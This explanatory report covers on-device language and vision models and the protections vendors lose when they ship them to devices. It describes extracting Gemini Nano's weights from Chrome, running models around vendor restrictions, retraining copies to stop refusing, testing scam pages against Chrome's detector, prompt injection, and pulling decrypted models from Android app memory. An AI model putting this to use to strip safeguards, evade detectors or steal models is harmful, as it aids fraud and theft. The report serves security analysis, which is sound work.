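# On-Device AI Models and the Loss of Hosted-Service Protections

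## Which models run on devices, and what a hosted service keeps from its users

On-device artificial intelligence means running a trained model on the user's own hardware, such as a phone or laptop. Narrow models have worked this way for years, finding faces in photographs or turning speech into text. Since 2024, the companies behind the main browsers and operating systems have added general language models, which write, summarise and answer questions. Hosted models, such as those behind ChatGPT, stay on the provider's servers, and people use them over a network.

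A company that hosts a model controls the only copy and sees every request. If it ships the model in software instead, everyone who installs the software gets a copy, including people who want to steal the model, strip out its restrictions or study it for weaknesses. How much control the company gives up depends on the model, the device and the attacker.

### Weights, inference, quantisation and adapters

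A language model is a long calculation with a fixed structure and billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers, which engineers call weights, or parameters when counting them. During inference, software feeds a prompt into the finished model, carries out the calculation and returns text. Anyone who has the weights and knows the structure can run the model without help from the company that trained it, and can also alter it.

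Size is the main obstacle to running a model on a phone. A model with 3 billion weights in a common 16-bit format, which uses two bytes per weight, takes up 6 gigabytes (GB) of memory that other apps also need. Quantisation shrinks the file by storing each weight less precisely. In a simple version, software divides the weights into blocks, chooses a scale s for each block, and replaces each weight w with the whole number q = round(w / s). At inference the device uses s × q in place of w. Four bits allow sixteen values of q, say from −8 to 7. If s is 0.1, a weight of 0.37 becomes 4, and the device computes with 0.4. At four bits each, the 3 billion weights need about 1.5 GB, plus a little for the scales.

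Rounding the weights reduces a model's quality somewhat. Apple limits the loss with quantisation-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the weights adjust to it. A thief who copies a quantised file therefore gets a working model, though a less precise one than the vendor keeps.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises a shared base model for one task. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Suppose one layer of the model multiplies its input by a table of weights W with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, about 4.2 million numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two smaller tables, B (2,048 by 16) and A (16 by 2,048), so the layer computes with W + BA. B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, one sixty-fourth as many as W. An adapter can be a separate asset with its own owner. For example, an app developer may have trained it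 on private data, on top of a base model that belongs to Microsoft or Apple. An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on.

### Why vendors run models locally

Google's Chrome developer site gives four reasons for running models on devices: sensitive data can stay on the machine, answers come faster without a trip to a server, server costs fall because users' devices do some of the computing, and features keep working offline. Microsoft gives similar reasons. According to its *Phi Silica transparency note*, which covers the language model built into Windows, no prompts or outputs go to Microsoft or anyone else during inference. Microsoft's *Build 2026* (2026), an announcement for its June developer conference, advertises "unmetered intelligence", with no charge per token (a word or piece of a word).

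These selling points are closely tied to the security problem. A vendor that never receives users' prompts cannot check them for signs of abuse. Without metering, it cannot cap the number of queries, and when a model works offline, it cannot cut off a user's access.

### The models that ship, as of late November 2026

Desktop Chrome can run Gemini Nano, the smallest member of Google's Gemini family. Google says the feature dates to 2024, in a statement reproduced in Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*. It uses the model for scam detection and for functions that websites can call. The model is not included in the browser's installer. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that the download usually begins when a page first calls one of those functions, after Chrome runs a small test on the graphics processor to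 decide which size of model the machine can handle. As of May 2025, Google (2024) required more than 4 GB of graphics memory, or else 16 GB of ordinary memory and four processor cores, and did not yet support these functions in Chrome on phones. Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (2026) reports that the model takes up about 4 GB once installed and requires about 20 GB of free space. Some users were annoyed in spring 2026 when Chrome downloaded a multi-gigabyte file named weights.bin without asking. The plain file name suggests that a PC's owner can easily get at the weights, and people have posted copies of Gemini Nano on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

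On Android, a system service called AICore holds one copy of Gemini Nano for the whole phone, and apps send it requests through ML Kit, Google's library for developers. In April, Google (2026) counted more than 140 million devices with access to the model. The current version at the time, nano-v3, ran on the Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26, according to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026). Its successor is based on Gemma 4, part of a model family whose weights Google publishes openly.

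Apple announced its third generation of foundation models in June 2026. Two of the five models run on the device. The larger of these, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion weights, which would take 10 GB even at four bits each, far more than a phone's working memory could comfortably hold alongside everything else. Apple therefore keeps the full set in flash storage. When a prompt arrives, a small block that is always active uses it to pick the groups of weights, called experts, that suit the request. The device loads those experts into working memory, joins them to a larger set of shared weights and runs the result as an ordinary model, choosing again from time to time as the answer grows. The usual method swaps experts at every token, but flash is too slow for that. Someone who captured the phone's memory during a single request would get only a fraction of the model, and would need many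 varied prompts, or the flash storage itself, to collect the rest, though Apple does not discuss this consequence of the design. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* notes that the model does not run on every device that supports Apple Intelligence. Apps have been able to call Apple's smaller on-device model since 2025, through a programming interface that also accepts adapters.

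Microsoft is replacing Phi Silica, the Windows model it derived from its earlier Phi-3.5-mini, with a new model called Aion Instruct. Phi Silica first ran on Copilot+ PCs, which have a dedicated AI chip, and later on some PCs with suitable graphics cards. According to *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026), testers will get the new model in late November, and Microsoft aims to have it on all eligible retail machines by late January. Aion Instruct accepts 32,000 tokens of input, compared with Phi Silica's 3,500. Most developers won't need to do anything, but those who trained their own adapters for Phi Silica will.

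Microsoft (2026) wrote in June that its Edge browser had used a model called Phi-4-mini for the past year and that the model's hardware demands had kept it off many machines. On 19 November Microsoft made Aion Instruct the browser's built-in model, according to *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* (Faisal, 2026). Edge downloads its model the first time a site requests it and then shares that copy among all sites, according to Microsoft's *Prompt API* documentation. Microsoft has also published the weights of Aion Instruct on Hugging Face under the permissive MIT licence, so anyone can download them.

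| Where | Model | Parameters | Who can call it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, desktop | Gemini Nano | About 2 or 4 billion, depending on hardware | Websites and extensions | Google |
| Android | Gemini Nano 4, in preview in April | Two sizes, labelled E2B and E4B | Apps, through AICore | 9to5Google |
| Apple devices | AFM 3 Core | 3 billion, dense (all in use at once) | Apple's features and other apps | Apple |
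| Apple's most capable devices | AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, sparse (1 to 4 billion in use) | Apple's voices and dictation | Apple |
| Windows | Phi Silica, then Aion Instruct | 3.8 billion, then 2.3 billion | Apps, through the Windows AI APIs | Al-Joundi |
| Windows on powerful PCs | Aion 1.0 Plan, announced in June | 14 billion | Apps that need planning and tool use | Microsoft |
| Edge | Aion Instruct, formerly Phi-4-mini | 2.3 billion, formerly 4 billion | Websites | Faisal |

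Some image generation has moved from devices to servers. Apple's Image Playground made its pictures on the device when it arrived in 2024, but Apple now lists the new version's model among those that run on its servers. Other image generators still run locally. Microsoft added one to Paint for Copilot+ PCs in 2024, and many apps run Stable Diffusion, a family of image models with public weights.

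The narrow models inside third-party apps are far more numerous and much less visible. A banking app may use one to read card numbers through the camera, and an identity-checking app may use one to decide whether a selfie shows a living person or a photograph. Google gives the size of non-generative models like these on the web as tens to hundreds of megabytes. Each app usually includes its own model in the package that users download. For a small firm that sells identity checks, that model may be the most valuable thing it makes, and fraudsters have a direct financial reason to learn how to fool it.

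### Five protections that come with hosting

Hosting keeps a model's weights secret because users receive only its answers. A rival therefore cannot simply copy the model, and nobody outside the company can retrain it. A determined rival can collect many answers and train another model to imitate them, but this does not reproduce the original weights. Secrecy matters only to vendors that want it. Nobody needs to steal Aion Instruct, so much of the worry about copying does not apply to it, although the other four protections still matter.

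A hosted service's provider also runs filters that check each prompt before it reaches the model and each reply before it reaches the user. People do fool these filters with clever wording, but they cannot bypass them. Refusal training, by contrast, makes the model itself decline certain requests, so it travels with the weights. On a device, the filters run on the user's own machine, which the company supplying them does not control. For Phi Silica, according to Microsoft's *Phi Silica platform card*, the app's developer sets how strict the filter is for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, while Windows blocks the most severe material whatever the developer chooses. Apple uses separate guardrail models for different languages.

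Providers limit queries by charging for them and by capping how many requests an account can make in an hour. These limits hamper the many attacks that work by trial and error, in which the attacker tries thousands of variants of a prompt or an image and keeps whichever gets furthest. When the model runs on a laptop, the only limits are the speed of the chip and how long the attacker is willing to keep trying.

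The provider of a hosted model can log each account's use and close accounts that misuse it. The logs let staff notice patterns that no single query would reveal, such as a customer asking for a dangerous procedure one step at a time. Not every hosted service keeps such logs. Apple says that Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run its larger models, stores no user data, so Apple has deliberately given up much of this protection for privacy. With local models, monitoring falls to app developers. Microsoft gives them two recommendations that are in tension: monitor how often the content filters trigger, and avoid logging prompts without the user's informed consent.

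Finally, the provider of a hosted model can patch it centrally. When someone finds a new way around the safeguards, the provider changes the model or the filter, and every later request uses the new version. Copies on devices have to be updated one machine at a time. Microsoft tells developers to build in a kill switch that turns off Phi Silica in their apps if a safety problem appears, which is sensible but leaves the model's weights on the disk.

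These protections depend on one another, so a vendor that loses one will usually find the others less effective. The provider can see from its logs which tricks are spreading and respond by changing the central copy of the model. A ban is a threat only because the user can't run the model anywhere else.

### Black-box access, in-place use and white-box access

Moving a model onto a device does not give everyone who uses it the same access. Black-box access is the ability only to send inputs and see outputs. Customers of a hosted service have black-box access, and so does a website that calls the model in a visitor's copy of Edge. The website receives text but not the model's weights.

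In-place use goes a step further, in that someone runs a bundled model where it is installed, without copying the weights, for purposes its vendor did not offer. For example, Microsoft counts Phi Silica's programming interface among its Limited Access Features, and developers need a special authorisation or token to use it, according to its platform card. A program that got answers from Phi Silica without that token would be in-place use. Its author would escape the vendor's terms, and perhaps the filters, but would still know nothing about the model's internals.

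White-box access is the ability to read a model's weights and the values it computes along the way. It lets an attacker calculate the gradient, which gives, for every number that goes into the calculation, the amount by which a chosen output would change if that number rose slightly. An attacker who wants a face-checking model to accept a forged photograph can find out which pixels to brighten, and by how much, with one pass forwards through the model and one pass back. With black-box access, the attacker has to estimate the gradient from the model's outputs. The crudest method changes one number at a time and checks the score again. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a single estimate takes 150,529 queries, and the attacker needs a new estimate after every adjustment to the image. Better methods need far fewer queries, but a rate limit can still slow them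 down.

Someone with a copy of a model can compute gradients with respect to its weights, rather than its input, and use them to retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

People usually gain white-box access to an on-device model by extracting it, which means obtaining a working copy outside the app or system that shipped it. They can then copy, inspect, alter and test the model without the maker's knowledge. A model can be on a device for years without the device's owner extracting it.

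### Three attackers

The device owner controls the machine and may be a rival company, a researcher or a user who wants to remove the filters. All five protections are relevant to this attacker, but what the owner can do depends on the device. On a personal computer, the owner can normally read any ordinary file, attach debugging tools to a running program and disconnect the machine from the network. On an iPhone and most Android phones, the operating system blocks the owner's access to system files, and the owner must first bypass those restrictions.

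An intruder who gets into someone else's device, through malicious software or by stealing the machine, has little reason to care about the secrecy of a mass-market model, since anyone can buy a laptop with the same model on it. The exception is an adapter that an employer trained on its own documents, which exists on few machines and may reveal something about those documents. Otherwise the intruder wants to read the victim's prompts, tamper with the model so that it misleads the victim, or use free computing that no provider can see. The loss of recording also hurts the victim, because nobody outside the machine is watching a local model. When a thief steals the password to a hosted account, the provider may notice a burst of strange requests and can cancel the password.

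The outsider has no access to the device and only supplies text or images that the model reads, such as a web page with hidden instructions that someone asks the browser to summarise. Microsoft acknowledges that Phi Silica may be susceptible to such prompt injection and that its filters reduce the risk without removing it. The outsider cannot switch off the filters on the victim's machine, though, so they still offer some protection, and a patch helps as soon as that machine installs it.

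One person can have two of these roles. Chrome uses Gemini Nano to help detect scams. A scammer who wants to evade it can install Chrome on their own computer, where they are the device owner, and test drafts of a fraudulent page against a copy of the same model with no rate limit or log. If they extract the weights, they can use gradients as well. When the finished page reaches a victim, the scammer is an outsider again and has touched nothing on the victim's machine. If the detector were hosted, its provider would have some chance of noticing the tests.

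## Copying a model out of a browser or an app

Gemini Nano in desktop Chrome is the best-documented case of people copying a language model that a company shipped to their computers. Chrome keeps the model in a folder named OptGuideOnDeviceModel, inside the directory that also holds the user's bookmarks and browsing history. The user owns that directory, so they can copy the file without an administrator password or special tools.

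*You can finally use the new Prompt API*, which a developer published when Chrome 148 came out in May 2026, traces how the model file reaches the user's machine. Chrome requests a component with a fixed identifier from Google's servers and reports the machine's hardware type. The servers return a list of download addresses, and Chrome fetches an archive, verifies it and unpacks it into a subfolder named after the model's version. Nearly all of the download is one file, weights.bin. Smaller files beside it hold the model's name, its settings and a signed list of checksums. The checksums let Chrome detect a damaged or altered file, but they don't stop anyone from reading it.

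### The copies of 2024

In mid-2024 Google was testing Gemini Nano in Chrome Canary, the build that gets new features earliest. A Hugging Face user called oongaboongahacker uploaded a copy of weights.bin from that build. *Inside Chrome's / Edge's silent 4GB AI install* (Gariépy) identifies this upload as the first public extraction. The posting, *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, gives the folder's location on Windows and instructions for running the file in a web page. *Chrome Prompt Playground* (Willison, 2024) reports a download of about 1.7 GB in the matching folder on a Mac.

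The uploader thought the file was in the TensorFlow Lite format, which Google designed for running models on phones and other small devices. Google does not document the format of weights.bin, so this identification relies on people who took the file apart. The recipe for running the model uses MediaPipe, Google's open-source toolkit for machine learning in apps and web pages. The user changes the model file name in Google's sample MediaPipe page and serves the page from their own machine, with no key or Google account. MediaPipe could read the file as Chrome had stored it, so Google cannot have encrypted it.

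That was a working copy outside Chrome, though the people who had it were unsure what kind of model it was. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to answer requests. The uploader of another copy, *gemini nano extracted from chrome*, at first took it for a base model and suggested applying the adapter to make it more coherent. The uploader then wrote in an update that the model seemed to have some instruction tuning, and added, "idk what the adapter is for then".

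Google later documented that some of Chrome's functions, such as the Proofreader, depend on LoRA weights, which Chrome downloads alongside the base model when a function needs them. Google's *Enhancing Gemini Nano* describes a similar adapter for summaries, which people could try in Canary from version 138. The 2024 adapter was probably also built for one browser feature, which would explain why the model could hold a conversation without it.

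Uploaders disagreed about the model's version. The model card of one conversion labels it Gemini Nano 2, while dejanseo's repository, *gemini_nano_v1*, uses the number 1 for a file of the same size as the original posting. That repository also contains the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and the closed-source engine that runs the model, a 7.62 MB library taken from Chrome.

Other people tried to move the weights into ordinary research software. *Gemini Nano Safetensors* is a conversion into a format that most such software can read. The conversion took 7 hours and 20 minutes on a machine with 32 GB of memory, and produced 3.24 billion weights with no code to run them. In BoscoTheDog's thread *Oh man*, several users discussed running the converted weights as if they belonged to one of Google's open Gemma models. One user reported that a second conversion was broken and that the files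 made for llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, did not work. The users decided it would be easier for llama.cpp to add support for Gemini Nano's own structure.

This failure limited how useful the extraction was to an attacker. MediaPipe runs the model forwards and returns text. Anyone with the file could prompt the model without limit and inspect every weight. But to compute gradients, or to retrain the model to stop refusing requests, they would also have needed working code for its architecture in software that supports backpropagation. The participants in that thread did not have that code.

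### Matching file sizes to parameter counts

*Understanding Apple's On-Device and Server Foundation Models release*, an analysis by the security firm Trail of Bits, puts Gemini Nano-2 at 3.25 billion parameters, which would take up 1.63 GB at four bits each (3.25 × 4 / 8). The file oongaboongahacker posted in *Gemini-Nano / weights.bin* is 1.78 GB, about a tenth larger. Scaling factors stored with the weights could account for the difference. For example, storing one 16-bit factor for every 32 weights would bring the total to 4.5 bits per weight, or 1.83 GB.

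The match shows that the file is big enough to hold the whole model, and that Google probably shipped it at about four bits per weight. It does not identify the model, because any model with about 3 billion weights would be near this size at four bits. The number of weights in the conversion is better evidence, because the converter had to unpack the file to get it. That number, 3.24 billion, agrees closely with the published figure for Nano-2, whereas Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, a model of the same generation, has 3.8 billion.

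Neither figure proves that the uploader left the file unaltered. To prove that, someone would have to compare the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from every byte, with the hash of a copy that Chrome itself downloaded. Hugging Face displays the hash of the 2024 upload. *You can finally use the new Prompt API* gives the hashes of the files Chrome was distributing in May 2026, so anyone can check a new posting against them.

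Unpacking the weights does not recover the precision that Google removed. The previous section's example weight of 0.37 was rounded to 0.4, and a 32-bit conversion stores the same 0.4 using more bits. The converted file is about 13 GB but contains no more information than the 1.78 GB original. One participant in BoscoTheDog's thread called the result "fake FP32", after the name of the 32-bit format.

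The same arithmetic is much less informative for the 2026 files. Chrome 148 downloads a 4.27 GB build on machines with a suitable graphics processor and a 2.86 GB build on machines without one. Gariépy found the larger size on his computer. Google describes the models as having about 2 or 4 billion parameters, but the files are too large for those counts at four bits per parameter.

| File | Size | Weights assumed | Bits per weight |
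|---|---|---|---|
| Canary, 2024 | 1.78 GB | 3.24 billion | 4.4 |
| Chrome 148, no graphics processor | 2.86 GB | 2 billion | 11.5 |
| Chrome 148, no graphics processor | 2.86 GB | 6 billion | 3.8 |
| Chrome 148, graphics processor | 4.27 GB | 4 billion | 8.5 |
| Chrome 148, graphics processor | 4.27 GB | 8.5 billion | 4.0 |

The 6 billion figure comes from Gemma 3n, an open relative of Gemini Nano. According to *gemma 3n E2B it ONNX*, the smaller Gemma 3n model has 6 billion parameters but runs in about as much memory as an ordinary 2-billion-parameter model, because it keeps its less-used tables off the graphics processor. If Google counts Gemini Nano's parameters the same way, the smaller build stores close to four bits per weight. That is a reasonable guess, but file sizes alone cannot confirm it. The larger build's size would fit either 4 billion weights at about eight bits each or 8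 billion at about four.

### Using a model without taking it out

A device owner who only wants free answers doesn't need to extract the model. The clearest example is *apfel* (Arthur-Ficial), a small Mac program that sends prompts from the command line to Apple's on-device model, with no key and no network connection. It uses the framework that Apple (2025) opened to app developers that September, so it doesn't bypass any protection. It lets any script on the machine call the model, but users still see only the text it produces. Apple has since added an official way to do this, so there is now less reason to use a program like *apfel*. One of its 2026 developer sessions covers writing scripts with a command-line tool called fm and a Python kit (Apple lists it among its machine-learning videos).

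Google's restrictions in Chrome were also bypassed quickly. Before version 148, Chrome let extensions, but not ordinary websites, send free-form prompts to its built-in model. Gariépy wrote an extension of about 30 lines that let him chat with the model. Chrome also tests whether a machine is fast enough, but a setting on one of its internal pages skips the test. The restriction and the setting are on the owner's computer, so the owner controls both. Malicious software can also access a built-in model on a victim's computer, as the section on unrecorded queries discusses.

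The closed engine is a stronger barrier than either of these. Chromium, the open-source project from which Google builds Chrome, does not include it, so the Chromium packages in Linux distributions cannot run the model on any hardware.

Microlink's *Call Chrome Built-in AI from Node.js without a GPU* (2026) describes a workaround that uses another Google build, Chrome for Testing. Microlink runs large numbers of browsers on servers to take screenshots and extract data from web pages. Its servers use Chrome for Testing, which is made for automated work and cannot download Gemini Nano by itself. A script therefore runs on a desktop computer where regular Chrome has already downloaded the model. It zips two folders, one with the weights and one with the adapters for prompting, summarising and detecting languages. It can then upload the zip file to cloud storage, from which every server fetches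 a copy. The servers need no graphics processor, and the company presents the new functions as coming at no extra cost.

This goes beyond in-place use because Microlink copies the weights onto machines that never downloaded them from Google. It allows less access to the model than the 2024 extraction did, since Google's engine still does the computing and returns only text. But a model that Google distributed to reduce the load on its own servers now runs on another company's servers. Chrome for Testing does not update itself, so Microlink's copies stay at the same version until someone packs a new one.

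### Later versions of Nano, and the other vendors' models

According to Gariépy, hobbyists kept the MediaPipe method working from about Chrome 129 to 135 by adjusting it to each version. The method became unreliable after the layout of the model's folder changed with Chrome 138. He found no confirmed public case of anyone loading the extracted file of v3Nano, the version in Chrome 147, into independent software. In January 2026, SanFengLee's *Upload 6 files* added material to a repository named gemini-nano-from-chrome, but an upload does not prove that the model runs.

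His negative finding is weak evidence that the job is hard. Microlink's copies work, though only inside Google's engine. A public engine, LiteRT-LM, also handles the model. Google's *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* makes this engine available to developers, and Google says it has powered many deployments of Gemini Nano, including the one in Chrome. The developer who examined Chrome 148 found that the browser still used its closed engine by default, with LiteRT-LM available as an experimental setting. Someone may have loaded v3Nano into LiteRT-LM without announcing it, or nobody may have tried.

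Nobody appears to have published a working copy of Apple's 2025 or 2026 on-device models. On iPhones, the operating system's restrictions hinder copying, and the larger 2026 model is also awkward to collect because it loads in parts. Mac owners have more freedom, but they may have much less reason to copy the model because they can easily call it through Apple's own tools.

It is unclear whether anyone has extracted Phi Silica from Windows or Gemini Nano from AICore on Android phones. There is less and less reason to extract Phi Silica as Windows moves to Aion Instruct, whose weights are public. Extracting a model from Edge is unnecessary. Its previous model, Phi-4-mini, was also available on Hugging Face, so anyone who wanted to run it elsewhere could download the original.

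### Why the copies may cost Google little

Stealing a model makes sense only if the thief gets something that isn't available legally, and Google gives away close relatives of Gemini Nano. How close they are depends on the version. In a May 2025 thread, *Will Gemma 3n be built in Chrome?* (Jax, 2025), Kenji Baheux, a product manager for Chrome, quoted an announcement in which Google called Gemma 3n its first open model built on a "shared architecture" that would also power the next Gemini Nano. An architecture is the structure of a model's calculations. Two models can share one and have entirely different weights, so the announcement doesn't show that Gemma 3n and that year's Nano are the same model.

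Asking the model what it is does not help identify it. *You can finally use the new Prompt API* reports that the model's answers often named Gemma, while in tests reported by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, they named Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

In April 2026 Google called Gemma 4 "the base model" for Gemini Nano 4 (McCullough, 2026, *Gemma 4*) and promised that code written for Gemma 4 would work on devices with the new Nano. This suggests that Google started from Gemma 4's weights and adapted them, though it also mentions further optimisation, so the two files may not be identical. Both statements concern Android, and the evidence for Chrome is thinner. PiunikaWeb (2026) spotted a setting in Canary that refers to Gemma 4, and a mention of "Gemma 4 Integration" in Google's preview programme.

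Gemma 4 has a permissive Apache licence, and Google publishes a single command that downloads and runs the smaller version, along with instructions for converting a version that a developer has retrained. A copied Gemini Nano comes with no licence or documentation, and Google has already rounded its weights. Compared with using Gemma 4, the copier gains only whatever extra training and adapters Google has added. These could help a scammer test drafts against Chrome's exact detector, but they offer little to a company that wants a small language model for its own app. Hugging Face counted only seven downloads of *Gemini Nano Safetensors*, a converted copy, in one month.

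Openly published related models also make a stolen copy easier to use. In 2024, the people who had the weights got stuck because they lacked code for the model's structure. Google now publishes models with the architecture that Gemini Nano uses, so someone who extracts Nano 4 could start from the public code for Gemma 4. If the two models match closely enough, that person would have full white-box access without working out the structure themselves. Nobody has shown this publicly, but I expect it to be much easier than the 2024 attempts.

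### When the shipped model is the product

A firm that sells the model itself has no such cushion. For example, a small company might make the selfie check described in the previous section and license it to banks, each of which includes the model in its app. The company publishes no open version because the model is what the banks pay for. A rival who copies the file from any of those apps benefits from years of collecting and labelling photographs without paying for that work. A fraudster who copies it can test forged faces against it in private until one passes, then use that forgery on a real bank. The company cannot control how carefully each bank protects the file. The next section covers a survey of 46,753 Android apps that examined how developers protect such models.

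An adapter falls between the two cases when a developer trains it on private data for a base model that anyone can download. Only the adapter is secret, but stealing it is more useful because the base model is public. Someone who steals an adapter for Aion Instruct can download the base model from Hugging Face, while someone who steals an adapter for a secret model would also need that model to use it.

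### Licences and takedowns

The people who posted Gemini Nano did not claim a right to do so. oongaboongahacker disclaimed ownership and linked to Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, which restricts what people may do with a model but does not license them to redistribute it. The uploader of *Gemini Nano from Chrome Canary 128.0.6557.0*, a version for another software library, wrote that the licence was unknown. Gariépy notes that Google has never licensed the file for redistribution and advises against building a product on the copies.

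A duplicate of *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0* was still on Hugging Face in July 2026, two years after the extraction, so any takedown requests Google may have sent had not removed every copy. A successful request would remove a page from one site but would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

Licences matter more to businesses than to hobbyists. A company that sells software has customers and assets to lose, and can avoid the risk by choosing Gemma or Phi-4-mini. Microlink's post, however, explains how to copy Gemini Nano to a fleet of servers without discussing whether Google allows it. The terms are vague even for people who use the model where Google put it. Google asks developers to acknowledge its prohibited uses policy before they call the model from a web page, and Mozilla has objected that it is unclear whether Google would hold the page's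 developer or its visitor responsible for misuse.

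## Encrypted model files and the key that must reach the device

Google ships Gemini Nano to desktop Chrome as a plain file, so copying it takes no skill. A vendor that wants to keep its weights secret will usually encrypt the file, scrambling it so that only someone with the key, a short secret number, can restore it. The standard method is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). A 128-bit AES key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Guessing the key is therefore impractical, so thieves exploit the fact that the device has to decrypt the model to use it.

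### Why the key and the weights both end up on the device

To answer a prompt, a processor multiplies numbers derived from the prompt by the model's weights. It can't do this with AES-encrypted weights, because AES doesn't preserve the numerical relationships between them. For example, the encrypted form of 0.8 is not twice the encrypted form of 0.4. Software therefore has to decrypt the weights first, which requires the key. If the model has to work offline, the key must stay on the device too. The device's owner can in principle read anything that its software can read, so the owner can find the key and decrypt the file, or copy the decrypted weights from working memory after the app has decrypted them.

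Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers, would let a device run a model without decrypting it. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) judged it far too slow for real applications in *SoK*, a review of research on stealing on-device models. Some vendors send the key from a server when the app first runs, so people who only download the app don't get it. This hinders bulk copying, but the owner still receives the key on opening the app. Other defences try to stop the owner from reading the device's memory. A trusted execution environment uses hardware to do this, as the next section explains. A locked phone relies on its operating system, and the protection lasts until someone breaks that system's security.

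Obfuscation makes code or data hard to understand, but the device's owner can still reach the plain weights. They may just not recognise them or know what inputs the model takes. Nayan and colleagues describe one variant, MMGuard, which adds an extra input to the model so that a stolen copy gives wrong answers without a secret token. But the app has to supply the token whenever it uses the model, so the token must also be on the device.

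### A survey of 46,753 Android apps

In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured how often developers protect their models and how well the protection works. They downloaded 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores. Their program, ModelXRay, unpacked each app and looked for machine-learning software and model files. Because 24 of the apps they checked by hand followed no clear file-naming convention, ModelXRay also considered folder names, file sizes and whether the app contained a machine-learning library. It found 1,468 apps with on-device models, about 3% of the total.

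ModelXRay measured a model file's entropy to decide whether the file was encrypted. Entropy is higher the more evenly the 256 possible byte values occur in a file. If pᵢ is the share of the file's bytes that have value i, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It ranges from 0, when the file repeats one value, to 8, when all 256 values are equally common. Good encryption produces bytes that look random, so encrypted files score almost 8. Unencrypted model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The researchers set the threshold at 7.99, the average score of a sample of encrypted models. Compressed files also score high, so ModelXRay identified them by file type and excluded them.

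This test is good but can make mistakes in both directions. Even random bytes score slightly below 8 in a short file, because chance makes some values a little more common than others. The expected shortfall is about 184/N for a file of N bytes, so an encrypted file smaller than about 18 kilobytes (KB) would usually score below 7.99 and count as unprotected. ModelXRay accepted files as small as 8 KB, but few useful models are that small, so this probably had little effect on the totals. The researchers also later looked closely at 23 Google Play apps that the program had marked as encrypting their models, and found that two did not use encryption and one did not use machine learning.

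Of the 1,468 apps, 602 (41%) left their models unencrypted, so anyone could get them by downloading and unpacking the app. The rate varied widely between stores:

| Store | Apps collected | Apps with on-device models | Share of those that encrypt them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 12,711 | 178 | 26% |
| Tencent My App | 2,192 | 159 | 59% |
| 360 Mobile Assistant | 31,850 | 1,131 | 66% |

The overall figure mostly reflects one Chinese store, which supplied 77% of the apps with models. On Google Play, about three-quarters of such apps had no protection. Much of the difference may come from suppliers rather than how careful the app developers were. SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells face-recognition software to app developers, offers encryption tools for its models, and more than 79% of the apps using its software had encrypted models, compared with around 20% of apps built on TensorFlow,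 Google's general machine-learning software.

### Reading the decrypted model from memory

The remaining 866 apps encrypted their models. For these, the researchers wrote ModelXtractor, which monitors an app running on their own phone and copies the model from memory after the app has decrypted it, so they never needed the key. Any app that uses an encrypted model has to hold a decrypted copy in memory for a while. In 12 of the 15 cases the researchers list, that copy stayed longer than necessary and was still intact when the app had finished with it. Models are also fairly easy to recognise, since common formats include standard words for the parts of a neural network.

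Extra layers of encryption made little difference. One app, which used Anyline's text-recognition software, encrypted both its model and the code that ran it. A loan app encrypted its models one by one, bundled the encrypted files and then encrypted the bundle. The researchers recovered models from both apps, because an app must remove every layer of encryption before it can run the model. The maker of a malware detector left the model file unencrypted and instead encrypted the inputs, a list of more than a thousand features such as the permissions that a suspect app requests. The researchers captured the decrypted list in the same way, which let them use the model.

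The study's best-known result is that ModelXtractor recovered models from 66% of the protected apps, but the researchers tried only 82 of the 866. They picked 23 at random from those on Google Play and chose 59 from the Chinese stores, favoring widely used models. They got the machine-learning feature to run in 29 of the 82 and extracted models from 18. That is 62% of the 29, slightly below the published percentage, and 22% of the 82.

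Many of the failures had nothing to do with encryption. Some apps required a phone number from a region where the researchers could not get one, and many of the loan and banking apps required a local bank account, but a local fraudster would have both. In the 11 apps where the feature ran but the extraction failed, the researchers blame the limits of their deliberately simple tool. A determined attacker could therefore probably have succeeded with more than 18 of the 82 apps, but a sample of 29 apps is too small and too selective to reliably estimate the rate for the rest.

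By comparing file fingerprints, the researchers found those 18 models in 347 apps, 40% of all the apps with protected models. Many developers buy their models from the same few suppliers. One SenseTime model for liveness detection, which checks that a camera is looking at a living person, appeared in 81 apps. A bank gains little by protecting its copy carefully if a photo app protects the same model badly.

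The work also took little time. The researchers allowed two hours per app, or at most 164 hours for all 82, which is about nine hours for each model they obtained, including failed attempts. At the time, Face++, another face-recognition supplier, charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline. Attackers could also steal the licence instead of the model, because developers usually left it unprotected in the app. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which apps from different companies used the same licence, including one licence used in apps from 12 companies. Some of this may have been legitimate sharing, but the use of one licence by 12 companies looks like copying.

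Encryption still made extraction more laborious. ModelXRay could search tens of thousands of apps automatically, whereas ModelXtractor needed a person to install each app, register an account and find the right feature. Nayan and colleagues conclude that even ordinary encryption is very effective against large-scale extraction. It is much less effective against someone willing to spend a day extracting one particular model.

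### Later measurements

Nayan and colleagues ran ModelXRay again on about 210,000 Android apps dating from 2020 onwards. They found 16,500 models, of which about 3,000 were distinct. About 49% of all the models and 34% of the distinct ones were unencrypted. They call this consistent with the earlier study and say the rate rose over the four years they covered.

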